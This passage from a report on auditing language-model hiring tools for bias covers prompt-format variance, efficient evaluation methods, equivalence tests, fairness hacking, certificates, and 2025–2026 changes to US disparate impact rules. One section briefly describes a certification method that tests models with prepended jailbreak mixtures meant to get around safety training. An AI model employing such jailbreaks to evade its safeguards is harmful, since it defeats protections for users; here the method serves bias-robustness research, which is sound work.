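There is less direct evidence on bias. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) measured how bias changes when developers quantize a model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The size of the change depended on which of five prompts the researchers used, and for many models its direction did too. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the interaction between race and a switch from rating to ranking job applicants at almost zero, though with a wide interval. Facchini's results also suggest some stability. The premium for elite founders remained significant after correction in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from the same model. The pitches differed in content rather than format, but a similar pattern across formats would let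 an auditor be fairly confident about the direction of a gap.

An audit therefore needs a pilot. Messing recommends a small one that crosses all the factors that vary in real use. On the safety benchmark, his estimates implied that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and add only another 5% to the reduction.

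Tonneau and colleagues found that results also vary with the signal used to indicate group membership. This variation is larger than the variation between names, so an audit that samples several first names but no other signal can generalise only to requests where a name reveals the person's race.

### Testing many prompts with few queries

Trying every application under every format soon becomes expensive. In 2024, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. It works in four steps:

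1. Draw combinations of prompt and question at random, keeping the number of tests per prompt and per question roughly equal.
2. Fit a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how favourable the prompt is (θ) minus how hard the question is (β).
3. Use the fitted model to fill in the combinations that nobody ran.
4. Average the results for each prompt, which gives the whole distribution of scores across prompts.

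PromptEval accurately estimated this distribution for 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, using about as many tests as it takes to run two templates in full. The middle of the distribution was easy to estimate, but the extremes, which matter to an auditor looking for the worst formats, usually needed more tests.

PromptEval would need a change before it could estimate a gap between groups. In an audit, θ would measure how lenient a format is and β how weak an application is. Each format has a single θ, so in the fitted model a lenient format helps both groups equally (in log-odds), and the missing combinations are filled in on that basis. The model would tend to understate the interaction between format and group that the audit is meant to find. An auditor could avoid this by estimating a separate θ for each group in each format and balancing the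 sample within groups. Maia Polo and colleagues did not test such a version, because they aimed to measure accuracy.

Other methods select the applications instead of the prompts. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) start with a small sample of queries and train two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models differ most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

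The researchers tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how reliably the model ranked people who had a given occupation above people who did not. The gap was the difference between the scores for men and women. The method needed 340 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 1,748 for an ordinary stratified sample. On a toxic-comment detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, it needed 144 queries instead of 5,956.

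The saving in queries on biographies is less useful than it looks, because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself. At a looser error target of 0.05, the method needed 148 queries and ordinary sampling needed 212. For the first hundred or so queries, the method did worse than ordinary sampling. It also requires a correct answer for every text, which an employer has for occupations but rarely for the quality of applicants. All the queries used a single prompt, so the result is D_f for one format. Hartmann and colleagues caution that their bounds hold only for the measure and the data audited, at one point in time. The best use of the saving might be to repeat the audit with other prompts. At 340 queries each, five formats would take 1,700 queries, slightly fewer than ordinary sampling needed for one.

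Auditors can also save queries by stopping early. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, set a tolerance for the gap in selection rates and update one number after every query:

evidence = log (best fit to the data with a gap above the tolerance / best fit with a gap within it)

The auditor reports a violation if the number rises above an upper limit, and compliance if it falls below a lower one. If the query budget runs out first, the audit is inconclusive, which happened often when the true gap was close to the tolerance. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries, but it helped little in these close cases. The researchers treat the two limits as practical settings without exact error guarantees. Running such a test under one prompt would also leave out the variation between formats, so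 the test could quickly reach a conclusion that is correct for that prompt but wrong for the population of formats.

Choosing queries selectively instead of at random introduces errors. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that the final score must account for how the tests were chosen, and that corrected scores become unstable when a few items carry very large weights. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports a comparison in which methods for picking a small subset of questions rarely beat a random sample when applied to stronger models than those used to develop them, although a later method did. This limitation matters to auditors who have to assess each new version of a model. Random sampling requires more queries, but its errors are easier to calculate and defend.

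Auditors could also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors query the same model with their own cases and exchange only summary statistics. If each also used its own prompts, the group would cover more formats than any one auditor could test alone, provided they shared results for each format and not just totals. However, standard safeguards against dishonest members discard figures far from the majority, so they would also discard the results of an honest auditor whose applicants differ from everyone else's.

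### When the formats are not a random sample

Any estimate that generalises beyond the tested formats assumes that they resemble a random sample from the population of formats. In practice, somebody writes them, often quickly. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from a wider universe of common ones. This is a reasonable way to set up the calculation, but three strategies that researchers picked for being well known provide little information about how much strategies vary across that universe.

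Averaging across formats also makes sense only if the model is asked for the same thing in each one. Messing requires prompt variants to share the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Four variants of an MMLU prompt met this condition, and accuracy under them ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before they reached one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the error variance from about 3% to 70%, making a steady model look unstable because of one faulty prompt.

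By this standard, rating and ranking are separate tasks, and an auditor should report them separately rather than treat them as samples from one population. In the five-format example, the gaps fall into two clusters. If formats 1 to 3 asked for ratings and formats 4 and 5 asked for rankings, the average gap of 8 points would describe neither task. Reporting a ratio of 0.90 for ratings and 0.75 for rankings would be more useful, because the employer could then switch to ratings.

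Similar prompt formats provide less information than the same number of varied ones. The thirty prompts behind Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio, for example, used only three tones. If tone affects the gap between groups, the auditor must divide the variance between tones by three, not thirty, when calculating the variance of the average gap. Paraphrases from a language model also tend to resemble each other. Maia Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 10,000 variations for one experiment and cut them to 100 by removing those that were too alike. That improves variety, but it doesn't make the remaining prompts resemble what recruiters would type.

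If an employer's software offers exactly five prompts and nobody can edit them, the tested formats are the whole population, and the narrow interval of 6.5 to 9.5 points is the right one. The auditor should then weight each prompt by its use and publish all five gaps. If recruiters can write their own prompts, the wide interval applies, but it describes only the average gap across formats. In the example, the gap under a single new prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in favour of group B to 20 points against it.

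The estimate is least reliable when someone chose the formats for their results. Messing recounts that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the top scorer's result. The best of 27 random draws is on average about two standard deviations better than the mean. With a σ_ι of 3.8 points, a vendor who tried 27 formats and gave the auditor the most flattering one could make an average gap of 8 points look like less than half a point. The auditor could not detect this from that one format, however many applications they ran through it. They have to draw the formats independently or obtain a record of every format the vendor tried.

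## From an estimate to a verdict

Once an auditor has estimated the gap between two groups, the employer will ask whether the tool passed. Auditors often call the tool fair if the gap isn't statistically significant. This rewards small audits, in which even a serious bias may not reach significance.

Researchers often make the same mistake of treating a non-significant result as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discuss a non-significant result do this, while only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. The 76% to 85% includes articles with soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", but more than half of the articles stated outright that the effect was absent in people in general.

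### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the equivalence margin until the data rule that out. The auditor fixes this margin before collecting data. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as the margin in favour of group A, and the other does the same for group B. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests rule out such a gap at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the gap to lie inside the margin.

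Suppose the employer's auditor makes two versions of each cover letter, one mentioning volunteer work for a church and the other mentioning similar work for a secular charity. The model decides whether to shortlist each version. L is the number of letters that it shortlists only in the secular version, G is the number that it shortlists only in the church version, and n is the number of letters:

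gap = (L − G) / n

standard error = √( ((L + G)/n − gap²) / n )

The auditor sets the margin at three percentage points. If 300 religious people apply each year, a gap of that size would keep about nine of them off the shortlist. The table shows four possible results. In each, the model changes its decision on 9% of the letters.

| Letters | L and G | Gap in points | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
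| 400 | 22 and 14 | 2.0 | −0.5 to 4.5 | Not determined |
| 1,000 | 60 and 30 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Not determined |
| 4,000 | 210 and 150 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Bounded below the margin |
| 4,000 | 270 and 90 | 4.5 | 3.7 to 5.3 | Gap shown |

With 400 letters, the gap is not significant (p = 0.18), but it could be as large as 4.5 points, so the tool does not pass. With 4,000 letters, a gap of 1.5 points is significant, but the tool passes because the data rule out a gap above 2.3 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each model on more than 24,000 paired job postings, and one significant gap, in favour of Black applicants, was only 0.37 points.

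The auditor can work out in advance how many letters the test needs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself, and it works equally well for two versions of a letter:

n = (z × √(share of letters whose decision changes) / margin)²

Singh uses 2.49 for z, intending an 80% chance of passing when there is no true gap. But a model has to pass both one-sided tests, so 2.49 gives only a 60% chance, and an 80% chance requires 2.93. With a 9% share and a three-point margin, an audit would need about 860 letters to reach 80%. An audit of 400 letters would pass a model with no true gap only 28% of the time. A model with a true gap of 1.5 points, which ought to pass, would need about 2,500 letters for the same 80% chance.

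This calculation covers one prompt format. In the earlier five-format example, the interval for those formats alone would fit inside a ten-point margin, but the wider interval for the population of formats they came from would not.

### Where the margin comes from

Drug regulators use a margin that resembles the four-fifths rule. As Tomek and colleagues note, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the average exposure they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Since 1.25 is 1/0.80, these limits are four-fifths in either direction. The drug rule requires the whole interval to fall within the limits, whereas the four-fifths rule applies only to the observed ratio, so a ratio of 0.81 from a handful of applicants passes.

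An auditor could apply the stricter version to impact ratios, but four-fifths is a generous margin. If the employer selects half of all applicants, it allows a gap of ten percentage points, or 30 of the employer's 300 religious applicants.

Other margins have weaker justifications. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from the largest gaps in an earlier study, so a pass shows only that a gap is smaller than one already published. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) required an audio detector's accuracy to differ by less than two points between men and women, and between other pairs of groups, with 99% confidence. It defends that margin on the grounds that random halves of a small sample can fail the test, which shows that the test is hard to pass but not that a two-point gap is harmless. The number of people affected is a better basis for a margin, because the employer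 and the applicants can argue about whether nine people a year is acceptable.

The auditor can also report the smallest margin that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of models' reports about their own computation:

smallest margin = size of the gap + 1.645 × standard error

For a gap of 1.5 points in 4,000 letters, this is 2.3 points. Readers can then compare it with whatever margin they think is right. But an employer who chooses a margin of 2.5 after seeing the 2.3 has not tested anything.

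### Checking that the audit could find a gap

For a conventional test, the detection floor is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.2 points for the audit of 400 letters and 1.3 points for the audits of 4,000. An audit is too small if its floor is above the margin, as it was for Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings in lending and triage.

The floor is only a calculation, and a coding error could make the real audit much less sensitive. Auditors can check for this by changing a known share of the recorded decisions to go against one group and running the analysis again. The analysis works if rejecting a further 3% of the church letters raises the estimated gap by about three points.

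This check begins after the model has answered, so it can't show whether the model registered the mention of the church in the letter or recognised the prompts as a test. To check the whole process, the auditor could add an instruction favouring one group to the system prompt and see whether the audit detects the effect.

Auditors also need to guard against false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the job applications, and the ratings of Black applicants seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to the comparison group. The apparent drop came from their sample, in which applications with Black names had already averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01. Auditors can also catch such errors by comparing made-up groups that differ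 in nothing relevant, since any gap between them must come from chance or from the audit.

### Who pays for an undetermined result

An auditor can reach three verdicts. A gap is shown if the whole interval lies beyond the margin, and bounded if the whole interval lies inside it. Otherwise the result is not determined. In the audit of 1,000 letters, the church letters clearly do worse, so the gap is significant. But the verdict is still not determined, because the interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points and crosses the margin. The auditor should report the significant gap as well as the verdict, since a court may care about it regardless of the margin.

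Someone has to bear the consequences when the result is undetermined. Courts have traditionally demanded robust statistics from plaintiffs to screen out spurious claims. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) argues that firms claiming their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that a firm defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that, before using the model, it made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one.

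The best argument for making the firm bear the burden of an undetermined result is that the firm controls the size of the audit and can usually get more precision just by running more queries. If undetermined results counted as passes, the firm would have the best chance of passing if it ran the smallest audit.

A small employer with forty religious applicants a year cannot get more applicants for the audit, and an undetermined audit is no evidence that it discriminated. Banning the tool might not help the applicants either, because the recruiters who would replace it have probably never been audited. These are good reasons not to treat an undetermined result as a violation, but they don't justify issuing a certificate. Anyone who makes a claim should have evidence for it, so the employer can't claim that the tool is fair and a critic can't claim that it discriminates. The vendor could run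 the larger paired test once for all its small customers. Until it does, applicants bear the risk of an uncertified tool, and where the stakes are high enough a regulator might reasonably forbid its use.

### Which formats have to pass

When an audit uses several prompt formats, the auditor must also decide whether the margin applies to the average gap, the gap in the worst format, or the gap in each format in use.

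The average is the right quantity when chance assigns the format. If the software shuffles the order of the instructions for every letter, all applicants have the same chance of getting each order, and the average gap measures the overall difference between groups. But if a format belongs to a particular job or recruiter, averaging is wrong because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found gaps in both directions among the models it tested. Non-White candidates had an advantage when job ads used inclusive language and a disadvantage when the ads stressed cultural fit. An average over ads and models could hide both effects, and relying on that average would repeat the "bottom line" defence that failed in *Teal*.

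Requiring a tool to pass in its worst format stops gaps in different formats from cancelling out, but it penalises thorough auditing. Suppose that forty formats have no true gap and the auditor measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The largest measured gap against one group will average about 3.2 points by chance. An auditor who tried only five formats would usually find a smaller maximum and reach a more lenient verdict. The worst format may also be one that nobody uses. Candidates actually had to pass the exam in *Teal*, so the case gives little support to failing a tool over a prompt that no recruiter would write. Looking for the worst format is still a good way to find problems, if the auditor retests it on new letters before drawing a conclusion.

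Testing each format in use fits *Teal* best. It also addresses Vohra and Ravikiran's warning that a pass under one format does not guarantee a pass under the others, and the employer learns which prompt to drop. But it requires a larger sample. If an even-handed model has an 80% chance of passing under each of ten formats, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing under all ten. To raise that to 80%, the auditor needs about 1,550 letters per format instead of 860, or 31,000 requests in total, which is fewer than Vohra and Ravikiran sent.

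The rule also needs a closed list of formats. An employer who lets recruiters write their own prompts has no such list, and can at most certify the average gap and state how widely the gaps vary. For most hiring tools, it would be better to lock the prompts and test each one.

### Choices made after seeing the results

All of these rules fail if someone can choose the data, the groups or the measure after seeing what each choice would produce. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, showed how much freedom such choices allow. They varied nine design decisions to build 61,440 conventional classifiers that predicted whether Americans on low incomes had public health insurance, and evaluated each one in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in how they grouped races, whether they left out small groups and which part of the population they used, such as one city or citizens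 only. The fairness measure was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, in the true positive rate and in the false positive rate, on a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1.

This produced 1,720,320 scores. For 94.51% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another, although its predictions were identical in both cases.

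Tiny groups probably explain part of this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and the score is the largest gap between any two groups, so one wrong prediction can change it a lot. Requiring an interval for every group would show that such scores are nearly worthless. But an evaluator could still merge all minorities into one group, which can hide a real disadvantage for one of them.

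Scoring choices can have equally large effects on language models' results. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer from its text, one model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) divide the deliberate versions of this practice into two kinds. One kind, hacking within a metric, means adding or removing characteristics, such as age or marital status, until the results look right. They used American medical survey data to test a classifier for gaps on 134 characteristics. The racial gap in equal opportunity, a fairness measure, was 12.1 points and just significant, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for 134 tests, the interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant.

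Meding and Hagendorff recommend correcting for multiple testing as a safeguard, and this protects a firm from critics who search for a gap. But a firm that wants a clean result could abuse the correction by testing a hundred irrelevant characteristics and correcting for them all, which widens the interval around each estimate. An equivalence test removes this incentive, because the wider interval would not fit inside any reasonable margin.

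Hacking between metrics means choosing the measure that gives the desired answer. In the same data, four of twelve metrics indicated bias against White people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this, because the metrics measure different things. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have received a medium or high score than White defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because reoffending rates differed between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of hacking, but the case shows why an auditor should justify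 the metric before seeing the results.

D-hacking, or choosing a model because it looks fair on one sample, can also happen unintentionally. Black and colleagues trained four types of classifier on ten random divisions of Boston mortgage data into training and test sets, using software meant to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points, about twice that of the others. Yet in its best division the gap was 6.7 points, which made it the fairest of the four. Applying a model to a new population caused a similar problem. A logistic regression model trained and tested in Boston's own county had a gap of 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby.

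According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), Karvonen and Marks found that instructing language models not to discriminate reduced gaps between groups in simplified hiring tests but stopped working when the prompts contained realistic detail.

Searching through enough prompts can produce either verdict by chance. If a vendor runs a separate, precise test on each of forty prompts whose true gaps exactly equal the margin, there is an 87% chance that at least one will pass. A critic who tests forty prompts with no gap has the same chance of finding at least one significant difference.

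### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a dated plan that fixes the groups, formats, metric, margin and decision rule before anyone sees results. The auditor can change the plan but must disclose the changes. Murphy and colleagues, for example, list five departures from their plan and explain each one. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because an employer who can keep repeating a failed audit will eventually pass by luck.

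The auditor should hold back some letters and prompts until the employer has frozen the system, so nobody can tune the system to them. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this with hypothetical applicants whom the firm has never seen. They add that developers who take a hidden test often enough can gradually fit their models to it, so the regulator would have to refresh the test.

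An auditor who reports that at least one format or group shows a gap must correct for the number of tests. The correction isn't needed to certify that every format is inside the margin, because the tool must pass every test to be certified.

Full reporting lets readers check the rest of the audit. Simson and colleagues recommend running every reasonable combination of choices and publishing the whole distribution of scores. Running only a sample can save computation. In their analysis of design decisions, a random 1% of the combinations was almost as good as the full set for identifying the most influential decisions, though it was poor for ranking the minor ones.

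Current practice is far from this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin set in advance or the item-by-item results needed to check it. Singh proposes that such reports include a margin, the result of the equivalence test, the number of individual answers that changed, a comparison of the sample size with the size required, and the individual results. All five would suit a bias audit, though an employer would have to remove personal details from the letters before releasing them.

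### Formal certificates

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, developed a method that issues certificates with a mathematical guarantee. It starts with a pair of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a man or a woman in some profession. It then works in four steps:

1. Draw a random piece of text from a chosen distribution and put it in front of both prompts.
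2. Collect the model's two answers and have an automatic detector decide whether they differ in a biased way.
3. Repeat this 50 times.
4. Calculate a 95% interval for the probability that the answers are unbiased, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which remains valid in small samples.

The added text was random strings, mixtures of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), or slightly altered versions of one jailbreak. With no added text, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers to the sentences about professions 99.8% of the time. With mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 22% to 42% for Mistral 7B.

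Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the guarantee covers any new text from the same distribution. But it concerns the average case, so an attacker who looks for the worst text may still succeed. It also relies on a detector to identify bias, and the detector's labels matched human judgments in only 76% of cases for the sentences about professions. The method counts refusals as unbiased, although a hiring tool that refused to assess anyone would be useless. With only 50 draws, the interval starts at 93% even if every pair is unbiased, so up to 7% of pairs could be biased. Lowering that to 1% would take about 370 draws.

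Recruiters rarely put jailbreaks before cover letters, so these certificates provide little evidence about the employer's tool. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* applies the same kind of guarantee to more realistic prompts, with synonyms and distracting passages, but it certifies correct answers, not fairness. A hiring audit would naturally use the prompts in the employer's log as the distribution, and the auditor would have to replace the bias detector with the signed gap in decisions.

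### What a certificate must state

For an employer whose software offers ten fixed prompts, a certificate could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The dated model name, the provider and the dates of testing |
| Interface | The hiring software, its system prompt and settings, and the task of shortlisting single letters |
| Formats | The ten prompts in the annex, each of which had to pass |
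| Groups | Applicants who mention church volunteering, compared with those who mention secular volunteering |
| Margin | Three percentage points, with the reason and the date when the auditor fixed it |
| Result | No 90% interval extended beyond 2.6 points; the detection floor was 2.1 |
| Expiry | Any change to the version, interface or prompts, and 30 April 2027 at the latest |

The entry for groups should name the signal of group membership that was tested, because a result for volunteering at a church does not carry over to volunteering at a mosque, or to Christians who never mention their faith. The entry should also state that the paired test does not cover disparate impact from neutral criteria.

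The interface needs an entry even when switching it seems harmless. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that nothing changed when models returned their decisions as function calls, the form in which software usually receives them. But the 95% interval for the shortlisting gap under function calls ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points. An equivalence test with a three-point margin would leave that result undetermined, because even the narrower 90% interval would extend beyond the margin.

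The certificate must expire because a new version of the model can reverse the bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while every model from 2024 or later favoured women or showed no gap. The racial gap also changed direction between generations. A new version with the same average score may still treat individuals differently. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. The employer should rerun a fixed set of letters every week to catch unannounced updates, and suspend the certificate if the decisions change by more than chance would explain.

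## What regulators require, and what they have withdrawn

None of the main American or European rules on biased AI requires a certificate as detailed as this one. As of December 2026, an employer can comply with all of them without testing more than one prompt. Of the rules in the table, only New York City's requires employers to publish a particular statistic, and the federal government is withdrawing the guidelines that the statistic comes from.

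| Rule | Outcome measured | Statistic required | Must the auditor vary the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII with the Uniform Guidelines | Selection, by race, sex and ethnic group | Impact ratio, read together with significance | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scores, by sex and race | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | None | No |
| California, Illinois and New Jersey | Discriminatory effects, including by religion | None in particular | No, but California counts the quality of testing |
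| Federal purchasing rules | Truthfulness and neutrality of answers | None | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Bias that could lead to illegal discrimination | Left to providers and technical standards | Not by name |

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. It also directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then instructed its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. The workers who had filed them could still sue on their own.

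In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact parts of its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce such rules, so when an agency drops them, private plaintiffs cannot bring those cases instead. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department will treat school policies that harm one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

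The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, followed in August by paring back disparate impact cases, which don't depend on discriminatory intent (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It said these cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

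### The opinion of June 2026

Disparate impact is harder to undo in employment law because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, therefore concluded in its opinion of 9 June 2026 that the EEOC had been applying an unconstitutional version of the doctrine, not that the doctrine itself was void.

The argument starts with the pressure that disparate impact suits put on employers. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, because it feared such a suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so the Office reasons that if unequal effects alone can create liability, employers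 will adopt quotas to protect themselves. It also reasons that the government may not push private firms into discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise itself. To avoid this, the Office reads Title VII as a means of exposing practices that probably conceal an intent to discriminate. It models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

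The Office makes three corrections to the EEOC's approach:

1. The employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests and other selection procedures count as job related unless they have no plausible connection with the job.
2. The plaintiff has to show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
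3. The plaintiff has to prove that a specific alternative would have less impact and serve the employer equally well, including in cost.

The first correction is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office lists high school graduation among the requirements it presumes to be job related, but the Court struck down a diploma requirement in that case. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, but the Court did not base its decision on discriminatory intent.

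Evidence about prompt formats could still matter under this narrower reading. If a model's scores for cover letters change substantially when the instructions list the same criteria in a different order, an applicant could argue that a cut-off based on those scores is arbitrary, which is the ground for liability that the first correction leaves open. The argument would succeed only against a very unstable tool, because a noisy score that still reflects experience has a plausible connection with the job.

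A new prompt also fits the third correction unusually well because switching to it costs almost nothing. The plaintiff would still need good evidence that the new prompt selects equally capable people. The Office would defer to the employer if an alternative's effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

An employer who learns of such a prompt and refuses to use it may be suspected of wanting the gap. But the Office considers it intentional discrimination to adopt the prompt in order to change the racial balance, even if the prompt never mentions race. *Ricci* partly resolves this problem, because the Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing prompts before the model has scored any real applicants is therefore safer than switching after seeing who was rejected.

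An employer who never audits faces neither risk, which for auditors is the opinion's worst feature. If liability depends on probable intent, not knowing about a gap is a fairly good defence.

The Office also declared the Guidelines' rules on validity studies unlawful. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, 19 for one based on the content of the job, and 25 for one based on underlying traits. Few small employers could produce all this documentation. But one item the Office singled out as excessive is a description of any statistical adjustment for imperfect reliability. The Guidelines also call for an estimate of a procedure's reliability, where feasible, when the employer justifies the procedure by the content of the job. These two provisions are the most useful parts of the Guidelines for a tool whose scores depend on the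 prompt.

### What only Congress or the courts can change

Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel guide federal agencies, but they don't bind courts. The law firm Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact, because liability for it remains part of federal law unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions.

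Under Title VII, the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its regulatory plan. The four-fifths rule in its Guidelines therefore never bound judges, and repealing it would not prevent them from using it.

Regulators are withdrawing the Guidelines in stages. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed them from its regulations through an interim rule that took effect on 31 July 2026, with a 60-day comment period. OPM kept the requirements that selection methods be job related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis. NT Lakis, in *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, describes the rule's practical effect on private employers as limited.

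The EEOC has split its own repeal into two rulemakings, one for the interpretive portions and one for recordkeeping, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review in October. The government's agenda projected final action on the interpretive portions in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule. The agenda also states that the repeal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

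For auditors, the recordkeeping provisions matter more. The Guidelines tell employers to keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. Without the Guidelines, an employer could more easily face a lawsuit with no usable data on who applied. The EEOC (2026) has separately proposed to end the reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. Seyfarth calls these reports the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on American workforces. Losing them would affect an audit of a hiring model less than losing the selection records, because the reports cover employees and an impact ratio is calculated from data on applicants.

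The EEOC can withdraw informal guidance more quickly. It took its 2023 document on AI selection tools off its website in January 2025, and Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that it has since revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The 2023 document stated that it had no legal force, so the duties it described haven't changed, but employers no longer have an official account of how those duties apply to software.

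Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it published that document, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that AI screening makes disparate impact law more necessary, because a system can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. In her view, the legal test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires. This is a strong reply to an approach based on intent, because a language model's preference for individualist cover letters does applicants the same harm whether or not anyone intended it.

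In their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* of September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states argued on constitutional grounds that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, or use orders and memoranda to change protections under federal or state law. They added that the states and private plaintiffs will keep enforcing those laws.

They are right about current law, but the Supreme Court could change it. The Court could adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's reading and do to Title VII what it did to the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*. Until a suitable case arrives, an employer who relies on the opinion is counting on a ruling the Court has not made, and people other than federal officials can still sue.

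The opinion also does not address disparate impact claims under the separate age discrimination statute, because age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. Derek Mobley brought one such claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue it on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

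### New York City's impact ratios

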